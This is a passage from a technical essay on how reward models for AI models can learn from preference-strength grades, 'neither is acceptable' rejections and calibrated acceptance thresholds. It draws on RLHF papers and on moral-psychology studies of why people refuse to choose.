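| Margin and scale (loss 2) | Yes | No | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margin, scale and length correction | Yes | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Only the first row isolates the effect of grades. For the smaller model, the 95% interval runs from 47.2% to 53.9%, so there was no detectable benefit. For the larger model, it runs from 51.4% to 58.2%, which suggests a modest gain. SimPO, an earlier method that ignores grades but corrects for answer length, did better than the fixed margin with both models, though only slightly with the smaller one.

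The combined method in the last row performed best, but it changes several things at once. Without the learned scale, its win rate for the larger model was 56.6%, so grades and the length correction alone accounted for less than half of its lead over ordinary DPO. A reward model judged the answers, and people might have judged them differently. Each result came from one training run.

### Asking which preference is stronger

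An interface could show raters two comparisons and ask which contains the clearer difference, instead of asking for a grade. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that this requires less precision than a numerical score. Their argument is the usual one for comparing answers rather than rating them on a scale, applied to preferences.

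Suppose a rater prefers a refusal to instructions for reading a partner's messages, and also prefers one pancake recipe to another. Asked which preference is stronger, the rater chooses the first. The reward difference between the recipes then serves as the margin for the messages pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(difference in the stronger pair − difference in the weaker pair)

If the recipes' rewards differ by 0.8, the loss pushes the difference between the refusal and the instructions well above 0.8. Training holds the 0.8 fixed when calculating the update, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by reversing the recipes' order, contradicting the rater's preference. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the size of the margin and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because training was unstable without these steps.

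A thousand preferences can form 499,500 pairs, but the researchers used only about twice as many pairs as there were preferences. When they made each preference the stronger one in a pair equally often, the model classified more of the weak preferences correctly. When they chose pairs at random, strong preferences had more influence and the assistant wrote better answers. The most accurate classifier therefore may not produce the best assistant.

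On RewardBench, both versions outperformed ordinary DPO, a fixed margin of 1 and margins taken directly from the original scores. But in the main experiments, the researchers calculated the judgments from language models' scores for individual answers instead of collecting them from people. They also left out pairs of preferences whose strengths were too similar, hard cases that human raters would face.

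Raters would also have more to read, since each judgment involves two prompts and four answers. A developer could save time by asking about two comparisons a rater has just completed. Comparing two moral objections may still take considerable thought, though it may be easy to decide whether a moral objection is stronger than a preference between recipes.

### What a grade means

The best way to train on grades depends on what "significantly better" means. Soft labels suit a grade that expresses how sure the rater is, a margin or a set of cut-points suits one that measures how far apart the answers are, and weighting suits one that shows how important the comparison is. These three things can differ greatly. For example, a rater may think a moral difference is very important but be unsure which side is right.

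Khorasani and colleagues tested whether grades of preference strength predict agreement between raters. They set aside one rater's judgment at a time and, when the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, checked whether the missing rater agreed. The missing rater agreed in 96.4% of cases when the others had mostly said "slightly better", and in 100% when their preferences were stronger. The researchers note that this can't show whether the strong grades reflected larger differences between the answers or greater certainty.

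The 100% agreement may also result partly from how Nvidia cleaned the data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if its three most similar grades differed by more than two points. If Nvidia cleaned the HelpSteer3 grades the same way, one rater could contradict the other two only when those two had said "slightly better". The cleaning would have removed any stronger disagreement, which would guarantee perfect agreement at the higher grades.

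Instructions can give the grades a more definite meaning. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose:

- "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, if neither answer was more correct or followed the instructions more closely
- "better" if one answer was clearly better but the other was still appropriate
- "much better" if only one answer was correct, only one followed all the instructions, or one was far easier to read.

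The guidelines also say that "better" can apply when both answers have faults. All these definitions measure how well an answer fulfills the request, which can conflict with a moral judgment. Suppose one answer explains how to read a partner's messages and another declines. Only the first follows the user's instructions, so a rater following the guidelines literally would have to call it "much better". The weighted loss would then give that preference three times the weight of a slight one. Nvidia's filtering should have kept most such prompts out of this dataset, but a developer who reused the guidelines on unfiltered prompts would have a serious problem.

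### A large gap between two unacceptable answers

A rater can also strongly prefer one of two answers while never wanting the assistant to send either. Suppose one answer recommends secretly installing tracking software on a partner's phone, and the other suggests reading a few messages when the partner leaves the room. A rater might mark the second "significantly better" because it does much less harm, yet reject both.

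With Llama 2's large margin and a current reward difference of 1, this grade pushes the second answer's reward up with a slope of 0.88, compared with 0.27 under the ordinary loss. It pushes the first answer's reward down with the same slope, as the rater would want. But the more strongly the rater objects to the tracking software, the more the loss raises the reward of the second answer, which the rater also considers wrong. The margin can't correct this by itself, because it changes only the gap between the two rewards and doesn't set a zero point.

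Pairs in which the rater rejects both responses can be common, as they were in Llama 2's safety labels. A developer who has asked about acceptability separately can leave out the margin for these pairs.

### Whether grades repay their cost

Recording a grade can take very little extra time. HelpSteer2-Preference puts the direction and strength of a preference on a single scale, so a rater records both with one click. Suppose choosing a grade adds two seconds to a comparison that takes two minutes. For Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, that would add up to nearly 800 hours. Raters could make only about 1.7% more comparisons in that time, so even a small improvement from grades could justify it. If raters needed 20 extra seconds to decide between "better" and "much better", they could instead use that time to make about 17% more comparisons.

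Supporters can point to the results for weighting and learned cut-points. Wang and colleagues found that weighting raised their Bradley-Terry reward model's RewardBench score by 1.2 points over the ordinary loss, and they conclude that such models should take preference strength into account. Strength grades also let a developer remove close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, and check whether a reward model errs on clear cases or close ones.

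Sceptics can reply that raters often disagree about the strength of a preference, and that the improvements are small or hard to attribute to the grades. Llama 2 gained about half a point from the margin, Nvidia's three DPO assistants scored almost the same, and the fixed margin gave Khorasani and colleagues' smaller model no measurable benefit. Nvidia's model trained only on helpfulness scores also did about as well as its best model trained from scratch on graded preferences. A developer who already asks raters to score each answer may therefore gain little by also asking them to grade the strength of their preference.

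Dataset size may explain much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues saw their gain with 6,766 training pairs, while Meta had over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and reported diminishing gains as its data grew. Grades may therefore be most useful for small datasets, which could include sets of moral comparisons if suitable prompts are scarce. But no experiment described here varied the amount of moral data, and results on helpfulness may not carry over to moral comparisons.

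A developer who has already collected grades of preference strength can test whether training on them still helps as the data grow, without collecting more ratings. The developer would train reward models on a tenth, a third and all of the training data, with and without the grades, and test them on the same held-out comparisons. If the advantage disappears with more data, the developer can leave the grades out of the loss, though they may still be worth collecting for filtering.

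## Training on rejections of both answers

A reward model can learn from ties and strength grades how far apart the rewards of two answers should be, but not how high a reward must be for an answer to be acceptable. As with plain picks, these labels only constrain the difference between the two rewards, and adding a constant, such as 10, to both leaves that difference unchanged.

Statisticians would call the zero point unidentified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine it.

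| Method | What the loss uses | Does adding 10 to both rewards change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with the Bradley-Terry model | The difference | No |
| Ties as half a win for each answer | The difference | No |
| Rao-Kupper or Davidson | The difference and ν | No |
| Margin | The difference minus the margin | No |
| Weighted loss or soft labels | The difference and the grade | No |
| Learned cut-points | The difference and the cut-points | No |
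| Asking which of two preferences is stronger | Two differences | No |
| Rejection of both as an outside option | How far each reward is from zero | Yes |

This is least obvious for Davidson's formula, which uses e^(reward of A) and e^(reward of B) separately. But adding 10 to both rewards multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by e^10, which cancels out.

The argument also applies to DPO, even though a reward of zero has a meaning there. It means that the assistant is as likely to write the answer as it was before training, which has no bearing on whether anyone should receive it.

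Only a rejection of both answers indicates how they compare with the rater's threshold for acceptability. If a developer fixes that threshold at zero, a rejection means that both answers fall below zero.

### Deleting rejections or counting them as ties

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference let raters choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs "so bad that trying to identify a winner is pointless". Wang and colleagues excluded those votes before averaging the rest. This was reasonable for their purpose, because the Bradley-Terry loss can't be computed from a vote that doesn't name a winner. Rho and Lee object that excluding them treats a judgment about the answers as bad data.

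Websites that rate whole models usually keep the rejections but count them as ties. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from people's votes, gives each model half a win for a "both are bad" vote. Two bad answers therefore bring the models' ratings closer together, just as two good ones would.

### "Neither" as a third choice

Rho and Lee train on the rejections instead. They adapt the economist Daniel McFadden's model of how people choose among several alternatives, with "neither" as one more alternative:

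1. For a given prompt, each answer has a fixed value. "Neither" has one too, which is the acceptance threshold.
2. A rater perceives each of the three values with a separate random error and picks whichever option then looks best.
3. The model subtracts the threshold from every value. "Neither" now has a reward of exactly zero, and an answer's reward is its distance above or below the threshold.

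If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probabilities are:

P(B chosen) = e^(reward of B) / (1 + e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

P(neither chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

The 1 stands for "neither", since e^0 = 1. Dividing the first line by the second cancels the long denominator and leaves e^(reward of B). Taking logarithms then gives:

reward of B = log P(B chosen) − log P(neither chosen)

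Every term on the right is a frequency that a developer can estimate from responses. The rewards have no undetermined additive constant, because adding 10 to both would reduce the predicted rate of rejections to almost zero.

In the messages example, two reward models fitted a rater's pick equally well, although one scored answer B above zero and the other scored both answers below zero. The table shows what each model predicts when raters can reject both answers.

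| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of B (instructions with a warning) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Reward of A (instructions alone) | −1 | −2.5 |
| Forced choice: raters who pick B | 82% | 82% |
| Rejection allowed: raters who pick B | 55% | 25% |
| Rejection allowed: raters who pick A | 12% | 6% |
| Rejection allowed: raters who pick neither | 33% | 69% |

With a rejection button, a few dozen votes on this pair would usually be enough to tell the two reward models apart.

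Among the raters who still pick an answer, B's share is 82% in both columns. So if Rho and Lee's model is right, deleting the rejections loses the information about the threshold but doesn't distort the ranking. Deleting them would distort the ranking if the raters who reject both answers would otherwise have split differently from the rest, as in the earlier example where they all preferred B.

### How a rejection changes the rewards

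Rho and Lee train the reward model by minimising the negative log probability of the rater's choice. The next table shows how strongly each choice pushes the two answers' rewards when A's reward is −1 and B's is 0.5.

| Rater's response | Push on B | Push on A | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks B under forced choice | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Picks B when rejection is allowed | +0.45 | −0.12 | +0.33 |
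| Picks A when rejection is allowed | −0.55 | +0.88 | +0.33 |
| Rejects both | −0.55 | −0.12 | −0.67 |

Under forced choice, each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. When raters can reject both, a pick raises the pair's combined score, because the rater preferred one of the answers to nothing, while a rejection lowers both scores. Here the rejection lowers B's score the most, because the reward model had wrongly placed B above this rater's threshold.

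A reward of zero now means that half of raters would accept the answer if it were the only one offered, and half would prefer no answer. B's reward of 0.5 corresponds to 62% acceptance. An answer therefore counts as acceptable if most raters would accept it, so B qualifies even though 38% would prefer no answer. A developer may want broader agreement on a contested moral question, and 90% acceptance would need a reward of about 2.2.

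The same idea works for rating whole models. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which predicts how models would rank on a particular prompt, adds an imaginary "bad" model to the Rao-Kupper formula and fixes its score at zero. When both real models have low scores for a prompt, the formula predicts more "both bad" votes. A model's score then gives some indication of its absolute quality, and every Chatbot Arena vote can be used.

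### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method on a task where an acceptable text was simply a positive one:

1. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma, with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews.
2. They gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it continue each one twice.
3. A separate sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 to 1, with zero as the line between unacceptable and acceptable.
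4. A simulated rater added random errors to the two scores and to the zero for "neither", and chose the highest.
5. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

The simulated raters were unreliable. Under the formula, they reject both continuations 24% of the time even when one scores a perfect 1 and the other −1, so the reward model had to learn the threshold from very noisy data.

The researchers then had the assistant write several candidates for each new prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They counted a false acceptance whenever the reward model scored that candidate above zero and the classifier scored it below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected text improved.

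A cut-off that suits a single answer is too low for the best of 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer with an inflated reward. If 98% of single answers to difficult prompts scored below a cut-off of zero, the best of 32 would score below it only about 52% of the time (0.98^32). To bring that figure back to 98%, the developer would have to raise the cut-off until only about 0.06% of single answers exceeded it.

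To calibrate their cut-offs, Rho and Lee started with 500 candidate prompts and selected those for which the assistant almost never wrote an acceptable review in 150 attempts. They used the scores of those attempts to set a cut-off for each number of candidates, from 0.26 for 4 to 0.75 for 32. The system then wrote 16 candidates and stopped if the best scored above 0.60. Otherwise, it wrote 16 more and applied the cut-off of 0.75.

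| Best candidate | 32 candidates, cut-off at zero | Up to 32 candidates, calibrated cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, above the cut-off | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, below the cut-off | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable, above the cut-off | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable, below the cut-off | 74 | 548 |

(Each column adds up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts.)

False acceptances fell by 70%. This was due to the higher cut-offs, not to writing the candidates in two batches, because two batches with a cut-off of zero produced 225 false acceptances. The main benefit of that zero cut-off version was speed, as it reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

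The stricter system also rejected about a third of the acceptable reviews, compared with 5% before, and 62% of the reviews it rejected were acceptable. At these error rates, an assistant that declines whenever no candidate passes would refuse many harmless requests.

Rho and Lee didn't train a forced-choice reward model for comparison. A developer could raise the threshold on that kind of model too, using some labelled answers to choose the value. The experiment therefore shows that rejections can supply a usable threshold, but not how much better it is than one from another source.

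The simulation also had a true zero point, which human moral data lack. The classifier determined which reviews were acceptable, every simulated rater applied the same threshold to every review, and the raters' errors had exactly the form that the model assumes. No classifier gives the correct score for helping someone read a partner's messages, so a developer could check the reward model's output there only against the judgments of more raters, who may disagree about whether such help is acceptable.

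### Where the zero point can go wrong

#### The answer that loses

A rater who picks B over A doesn't say whether A is acceptable. Rho and Lee's evaluation therefore converts each rejection of both answers into two "unacceptable" labels, but each pick into a single "acceptable" label for the winner, with no label for the loser. The training loss still lowers the loser's reward, however good the rater thought that answer was. With enough raters, increases should offset these decreases, since a good answer will win some of its comparisons. But when most pairs have only one rater, a developer who needs to know whether A is acceptable has to ask the rater.

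#### Whose threshold, and for which prompt

Rho and Lee let the threshold differ between prompts, but they estimate only an answer's distance from it. This makes rewards comparable across prompts, which they aren't in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward of 2 means about 88% acceptance, whether the answer is a pancake recipe or is about a partner's phone. However, a low reward doesn't show whether the answer is poor or the standard is high, or whether the objection is moral.

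Raters' thresholds differ too, and the model treats those differences as random error. If 60% of raters see nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages and 40% would never accept it, the model scores an answer that allows it as mildly acceptable, which hides the moral division. Thresholds also change over time. If voters have become harsher, as Chen and colleagues argue, a zero point based on old votes would be too lenient by current standards.

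#### Independent errors

The formula assumes that a rater's error about A is unrelated to the error about B. Rho and Lee call this a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt with an outside option, but say that tasks with related alternatives need a richer model. Two answers to the same prompt are often closely related, and a moral objection to one will usually apply to both.

Suppose that 62% of raters would accept answer B by itself and 38% would prefer no answer, which gives B a reward of 0.5. The developer then shows B beside a paraphrase of it. The formula treats the paraphrase as a separate chance of acceptance, so it predicts that rejections will fall to 23%. But raters who object to helping will also object to the paraphrase, so rejections stay at 38% and the two answers split the other 62% equally. Fitting the model to these responses gives each answer a reward of log(31/38), or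 about −0.2, which wrongly implies that most raters would find the answer unacceptable by itself.

This assumption does little harm when raters must choose between two answers, because there is no third option whose share it could get wrong. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) tested it with more answers, using simulated raters who mostly preferred GPT-4's responses to those of the older GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred response about 70% of the time. When each training example offered four responses, accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher, probably because similar GPT-4 responses split the votes. The experiment had no "neither" option, but adding one to an ordinary pair also gives raters more than two options.

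#### Rebalancing the data

Developers often rebalance a dataset in which one kind of label dominates, but doing this with rejections moves the zero point. In the second column of the messages table, 69% of raters reject both answers. If a developer randomly deletes rejections until they make up a third of the responses, the estimated rewards of B and A rise by about 1.5, from −1 and −2.5 to 0.5 and −1. These rewards match the first column, so B now counts as acceptable although no rater has changed their mind.

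In the extreme case where every rejection is deleted, raising all the rewards would always lower the outside-option loss further, and the rewards would no longer have a zero point.

A developer who knows what share of the rejections was deleted can subtract the resulting shift. Developers can also safely oversample prompts that are likely to provoke rejections, as long as they select the prompts before anyone votes, because this doesn't change the proportions of votes within each prompt.

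Rho and Lee recommend treating the share of rejections as information about the assistant. If the share is very high, the assistant needs better training before its answers are worth ranking. If it is very low, nearly everything passes, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough.

### Absolute information from rankings alone

Meta's experience suggests that a reward model trained only on picks can recognise an unacceptable answer, although the identification argument seems to imply that it can't. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), three people rated the quality of individual answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta compared the ratings with its reward models' scores. On average, answers with higher ratings had higher rewards, for both helpfulness and safety. Meta concluded that a reward could measure the quality of a single answer, even though the models had learned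 from comparisons.

The safety half of that result is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta's final safety model was also trained on labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, so if the test used that model, its scores didn't come from rankings alone. The helpfulness model wasn't trained on such labels. Individual rewards can also overlap a good deal even when the averages differ, so an answer rated 3 may still have a higher reward than one rated 5.

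In a second experiment, Touvron and colleagues separated the two sources of information by training one safety model on rankings only and another with an additional loss that taught it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. They then counted how many unsafe answers each model scored below a fixed cut-off of 0.5 (a reward of zero before the sigmoid function).

| | Rankings only | With safe/unsafe labels |
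|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers below the cut-off | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Picks predicted, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Picks predicted, one answer safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Picks predicted, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Picks predicted, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The ranking-only model caught nearly three quarters of the unsafe answers, though its loss included no threshold. Adding the labels raised that figure by 17 points but barely improved the model's predictions of which answer raters would pick. This is what one would expect from the identification argument.

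The table doesn't include the share of safe answers that also fell below the cut-off. A reward model that scored every answer below the cut-off would catch all the unsafe ones, but it would also reject all the safe ones. Some of the 17 points could therefore come from lower scores overall instead of better separation of safe from unsafe answers.

Meta also used the absolute score in training. If a prompt looked risky or an answer's safety score was below 0.15, Meta trained the assistant on the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers scored that low.

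Meta's example of an answer between the two cut-offs is a clear explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up. The answer scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag it and a cut-off of 0.15 would not, so whoever sets the cut-off is in effect deciding what the assistant should explain.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia were more sceptical than Meta's researchers. They warn that a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Their best reward model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so a cut-off at zero would be near the top of the range. To filter data by an absolute standard, they recommend a model trained on raters' helpfulness scores, because its outputs keep the meaning of the original scale, where 0 is not helpful and 4 is perfectly helpful.

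### How both can be true

The identification argument is about what can be proved from a set of picks. It doesn't show which of the equally good solutions training will reach, and in practice the result isn't random.

Sun and colleagues point out that a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each answer. The reward model therefore has to predict rewards from features shared by answers to many prompts.

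Suppose raters choose a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, and the network learns to give a lower reward to detailed help with causing harm. It then scores two sets of instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house, which raters have only compared with each other. Those comparisons don't show that both answers are unacceptable, but the network gives both a low reward because they share the feature it learned from the bomb example. Meta's safety data had plenty of examples like the bomb one, since exactly one of the two answers was safe in 18% of comparisons.

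A network that added 10 to the reward of every answer about burglary would fit the picks just as well. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, because the adjustment wouldn't improve the fit to any comparison. Fitting the picks therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores will be right, but they can still be right much of the time.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a neural network trained on comparisons approaches the true reward except for a single constant shared across the whole dataset. That constant depends partly on the network's rewards at the start of training. If they begin near zero and each pick raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, the average reward in the training data may stay close to zero.

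Meta may have been lucky that about 44% of the answers in its safety comparisons were unsafe by its own labels. The average answer was therefore probably close to the line between safe and unsafe. If only 5% had been unsafe, a cut-off near the average would have flagged a large share of the safe answers.

Sun and colleagues also propose having raters compare answers to different prompts. A rater might judge whether a pancake recipe answers its prompt better than a set of instructions for reading a partner's messages answers its own. Such comparisons would put the rewards for different prompts on one scale, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards would change the loss. But they would not determine a constant added to every reward, because a rater who prefers one answer may still find both acceptable, or neither.

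A developer with only forced choices could therefore estimate that constant from a modest number of answers that raters have labelled acceptable or not. This would work for requests that resemble the training data, but it could fail for a request where every answer the raters saw had the same moral fault. For example, if raters have never compared instructions for reading a partner's messages with a refusal, or with anything similar, nothing in the training data would lower the reward for those instructions. The raters' picks would teach the network that adding a warning makes the instructions better, and a constant estimated from other prompts wouldn't correct their reward.

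## Testing whether a rejection is a moral judgment

People sometimes refuse a comparison because the options seem equal, because they can't weigh one against the other, or because they object to the question. The outside-option model instead treats every rejection as meaning that both answers fall below the rater's acceptance threshold. The most direct evidence on why people refuse comes from experiments on self-driving cars and kidney transplants, in which researchers required some participants to choose and let others avoid choosing.

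### A third option for self-driving cars

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors which people a self-driving car should kill if it can't save everyone. Visitors have to choose one of two accidents. Their millions of choices suggested that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the forced choice had produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to say which group a car should save, such as men or women, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also say that the car should treat both groups equally. Between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women when they had to pick a group, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an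 option.

The 87.7% may reflect a real leaning, but almost nobody wanted a car to act on it. People's use of the third option, equal treatment, also depended on the question. It was not the most common answer when they were asked whether a car should save more lives or fewer.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first two options named the people the car would kill, while the third didn't mention killing. The third policy could also be described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing.

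Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second survey of 843 Americans. The third option was now for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose it. But as Awad and colleagues note, on half of the questions support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey.

In Awad and colleagues' own data, Moral Machine users could set a slider for each feature after 13 decisions, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, equality was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but most people still favoured the young. The sliders and the accident scenarios clearly conflicted only on social status. Users tended to save high-status people in the scenarios but preferred equality on the slider. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference from the scenarios,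 so users who had favoured high-status people had to move it to choose equality.

"Equal treatment" also doesn't specify what the car should do. If a woman is in its path and it could swerve into a man, ignoring gender doesn't determine whether it should swerve. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore gave 102 people a third option that specified what the car would do. Across three dilemmas, 76% chose it when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant deciding at random and 61% when it meant alternating between the two groups.

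| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, decide at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples and questions differ, so the wording may not account for the whole decline. But a designer should expect the label on a rejection button to affect how often raters click it, especially where opinions are less settled. "Neither is acceptable" has the same gap as "equal treatment", because it rules out both answers without specifying what the assistant should do instead. In the messages example, a rater might want a refusal, a question about what is going on in the relationship, or instructions that work.

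### Flipping a coin for a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of about 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin". Over 15 questions, the second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%). Between 7 and 35 of the 62 people chose it, depending on the question.

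The researchers then tested two common ways of handling such responses. The more popular patient received 83% of the votes when everyone had to choose. Among people who could flip a coin, that patient's share was 89% after discarding the coin flips and 77% after counting each one as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from the 83% share were statistically significant.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose. Many of them apparently had a leaning but chose not to act on it, as in the survey about men and women. A rater who rejects two answers may likewise have a ranking that the interface doesn't record.

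A larger study tried to explain the coin flips. 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients, and 26 never used the coin. For each of the other 106, McElfresh and colleagues fitted models of several explanations to half of the person's responses and tested them on the rest. The model for one explanation, that neither patient seems deserving enough, has the same formula as Rho and Lee's model of rejections. The model for another, that the difference between the patients is too small, resembles the Rao-Kupper model of ties.

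| Explanation for flipping a coin | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The difference between the patients is too small | 29 (27%) |
| Both patients are deserving | 22 (21%) |
| The difference is too large | 11 (10%) |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | 8 (8%) |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |
| None (a small neural network) | 30 (28%) |
| None (a standard choice model or random responses) | 6 (6%) |

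So the model that treats a refusal as "neither is good enough" fitted only 8 people best. A refusal was more likely to mean that the patients were too similar or that both deserved the kidney. (The neural network came first for many people, but its median performance on new responses was slightly worse than random guessing, and it doesn't explain anyone's reasons.)

I would be wrong to carry the 8% over to AI answers, however.

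"Neither is good enough" is a more natural response when comparing an assistant's answers, because the assistant can decline to send either one, whereas one of the two patients had to receive the kidney. The explanations were also hard to tell apart because each was fitted to only 20 responses per person. "Neither is deserving enough" was the second-best explanation for 32 people, more than any other explanation.

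*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the coin with more specific options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". These options would help distinguish people's reasons, but the paper tested them only on language models from 2024 and early 2025, which rarely chose any of them.

They also trained four smaller models on 3,960 of the human decisions from the coin-flip study. Before training, the models never flipped a coin. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient, and the models didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person did. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models weren't told whose decision they were predicting. Still, a model can learn to refuse about as often as people do without learning which cases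 people refuse.

### Six reasons behind one button

The table applies these reasons, and some others, to the messages example. It assumes an interface whose only way out is a "neither" button.

| Why the rater clicks "neither" | The rater's view | What the developer should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are wrong | Nobody should get this help, though the warning makes B less bad | The assistant should decline, and B ranks above A |
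| Both answers are poor | Helping is fine, but the steps don't work | The assistant should give better instructions |
| Both answers are equal | Helping is fine, and the warning changes nothing | Either answer will do |
| The values are not comparable | A respects the user's choice and B shows concern for the partner, and neither matters more | The answers are neither ranked nor equal |
| The comparison is objectionable | Nobody should rank ways of invading someone's privacy | The assistant should decline, and the rater has no ranking to give |
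| The rater doesn't want responsibility | Someone else should decide this | Nothing about either answer |

For the last reason, McElfresh and colleagues cite research finding that people often "do not want to play god" in moral situations. Some of the raters who find the answers equal would use a tie button, but raters with any of the other five reasons would still make the same click. The outside-option loss would lower both rewards in every case, although only three of the six raters think the assistant shouldn't send these answers.

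### When neither answer is better and they aren't equal

Suppose a user fears that their partner is planning self-harm and asks how to access the partner's messages. One answer gives instructions, and the other declines but explains how to raise the subject with the partner and reach a crisis line. A rater may find each answer better in one respect but neither better overall.

If the answers were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a clearer opening sentence in the refusal, should make it the better answer. But a rater who was torn before will probably still be torn. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career wouldn't be better than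 the musical one either, so the two can't have been equal.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Boot thinks the argument supports Raz's view that such options can't be compared at all. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than".

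An ordinary reward model can't represent parity or incomparability, because it gives each answer a single number. If it learns from a tie to give the instructions and the refusal the same score, the clearer opening sentence is enough to make the refusal score higher.

A developer could test the argument on raters by improving one answer, checking that they prefer the new version to the old one, and repeating the original comparison. If they still can't choose, the answers may not have been equal. But raters who overlook small differences could respond the same way. Suppose they notice only gaps above 0.8, and the two answers are worth 0 and 0.5. If the first answer improves from 0 to 1, they notice the improvement, but they still see no difference between the two answers because the gap is only 0.5.

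Improving each answer in turn helps to rule out the possibility that the rater overlooked a small difference. If the second answer rises by 1 instead, it leads the first by 1.5, which the rater should notice. The two possible leads add up to twice the improvement, so at least one must exceed the smallest noticeable gap. A rater who remains undecided both times probably has another reason, but raters can be inconsistent, so a developer would need several such cases.

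### When the rater objects to comparing

Some people refuse to trade off certain values against anything else. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, argue that these values express absolute rules about actions, not judgments about consequences. In Lim and Baron's example, a person is asked how many animal species people should allow to die out each year and answers none, under any circumstances.

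One predicted sign of a protected value is insensitivity to quantity. A rater who treats privacy as a protected value might think that reading one of a partner's messages is as wrong as reading them all. That rater would see little point in rating one set of instructions "slightly better" because it exposes less of the partner's life.

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote a definition by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which a sacred value "precludes comparisons" as well as trade-offs with ordinary values. When Tetlock's team proposed exchanging such values for money (a taboo trade-off), participants responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning acts that reaffirm their values. Asking people to choose the better of two guides to spying on a partner could provoke a milder version of the same reaction.

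How absolute these values are may depend on how the question is asked. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways and reproduced the earlier insensitivity to quantity with one of them. A rater who refuses one comparison might therefore be willing to rank the same answers if asked a different question, such as which would do less harm.

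### Comparing rejections with moral labels

A developer can measure how well rejections track moral judgments by collecting both for the same pairs:

1. Select 1,000 pairs before anyone judges them. Include many in which the answers would work but some people would object to sending them.
2. Have raters compare each pair with a "neither is acceptable" button available, and ask for a reason after every rejection.
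3. A few weeks later, show the same raters each answer alone and in a new order. Ask whether it would be wrong to send, and separately whether it is good enough.
4. Repeat the third step for a sample of answers, to see how consistent the raters' labels are.
5. Count how often a rejection coincides with two "wrong to send" labels.

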